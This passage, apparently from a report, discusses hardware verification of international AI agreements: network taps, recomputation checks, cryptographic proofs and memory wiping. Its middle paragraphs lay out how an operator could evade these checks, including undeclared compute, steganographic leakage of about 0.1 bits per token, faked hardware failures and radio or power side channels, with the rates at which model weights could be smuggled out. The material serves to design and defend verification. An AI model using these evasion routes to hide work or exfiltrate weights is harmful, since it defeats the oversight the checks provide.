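Cryptographic proofs like the one Song proposes could eventually avoid the problem. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take 28 days on one GPU. If proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, as Cankaya assumes from zkLLM's results, the same number of proofs for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 65 days on one GPU, or one day on 65 GPUs. However, the proofs use integers, and nobody has yet shown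 how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding in such a proof.

Results also come too late to block a harmful answer. The system is meant to deter states that want to avoid being caught. Cankaya sees an advantage in checking old records, because the verifier can recheck them with better software and anyone cheating has to anticipate tools that don't exist yet. This works only while the operator has to keep the plaintext.

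The taps also don't record the traffic between accelerators. Cankaya leaves this traffic out because it needs far more bandwidth, because devices that clean it would slow the model, and because the tensors on those links mean little without the text. Since this traffic isn't recorded, an operator could use spare capacity for undeclared work and then try to smuggle out the results.

The operator could most easily hide results in the answers, and Rinberg and colleagues' check is meant to limit this. Because the check tolerates rounding errors, the operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage. The operator could also send data by faking hardware failures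 in the middle of answers, but this would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

The operator could also bypass the gateway with radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second with filters, shielding and jamming, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the channel could still carry 11 MB a day, or 2.7 million tokens at four bytes each. That limit would stop a state from smuggling out a secretly trained model, but not from getting several thousand pages of advice a day from a model it isn't allowed to use.

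In reply, Cankaya proposes checking that the hardware has little capacity left for hidden work. One method is compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues also propose. Another is to fill all of a machine's memory with random data and require the machine to return randomly chosen pieces within a deadline. A machine that had kept a hidden model would lack room for all the data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Filling the memory also erases its previous contents, so any model run afterward would have to enter through the tap, which would record its weights. Wiping would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

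None of this helps against a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. The Oxford paper leaves undeclared sites out of its scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips that the tracking misses.

### Prototypes and tests

Network taps are an established product. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Some traders on such networks have reason to hide what they do, but the exchange trusts its own equipment. Whether two rivals could verify each other's devices has not been tested.

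The engineering company Amodo Design is working on that hardware. Cankaya reports that the company has compared different kinds of taps for signal loss, reliability and delay, and is investigating whether passive splitters work on the fastest links, which send 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. If they do, a verifier could randomly sample traffic inside a cluster without slowing it down. Amodo has also run a first test of memory wiping, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work.

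Recomputation has drawn wider interest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The program included recomputation, confidential computing and analog sensors. But nobody appears to have connected a hardware tap to an evaluation environment and traced a request through the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration would need only an inference server, an FPGA gateway and a verification server.
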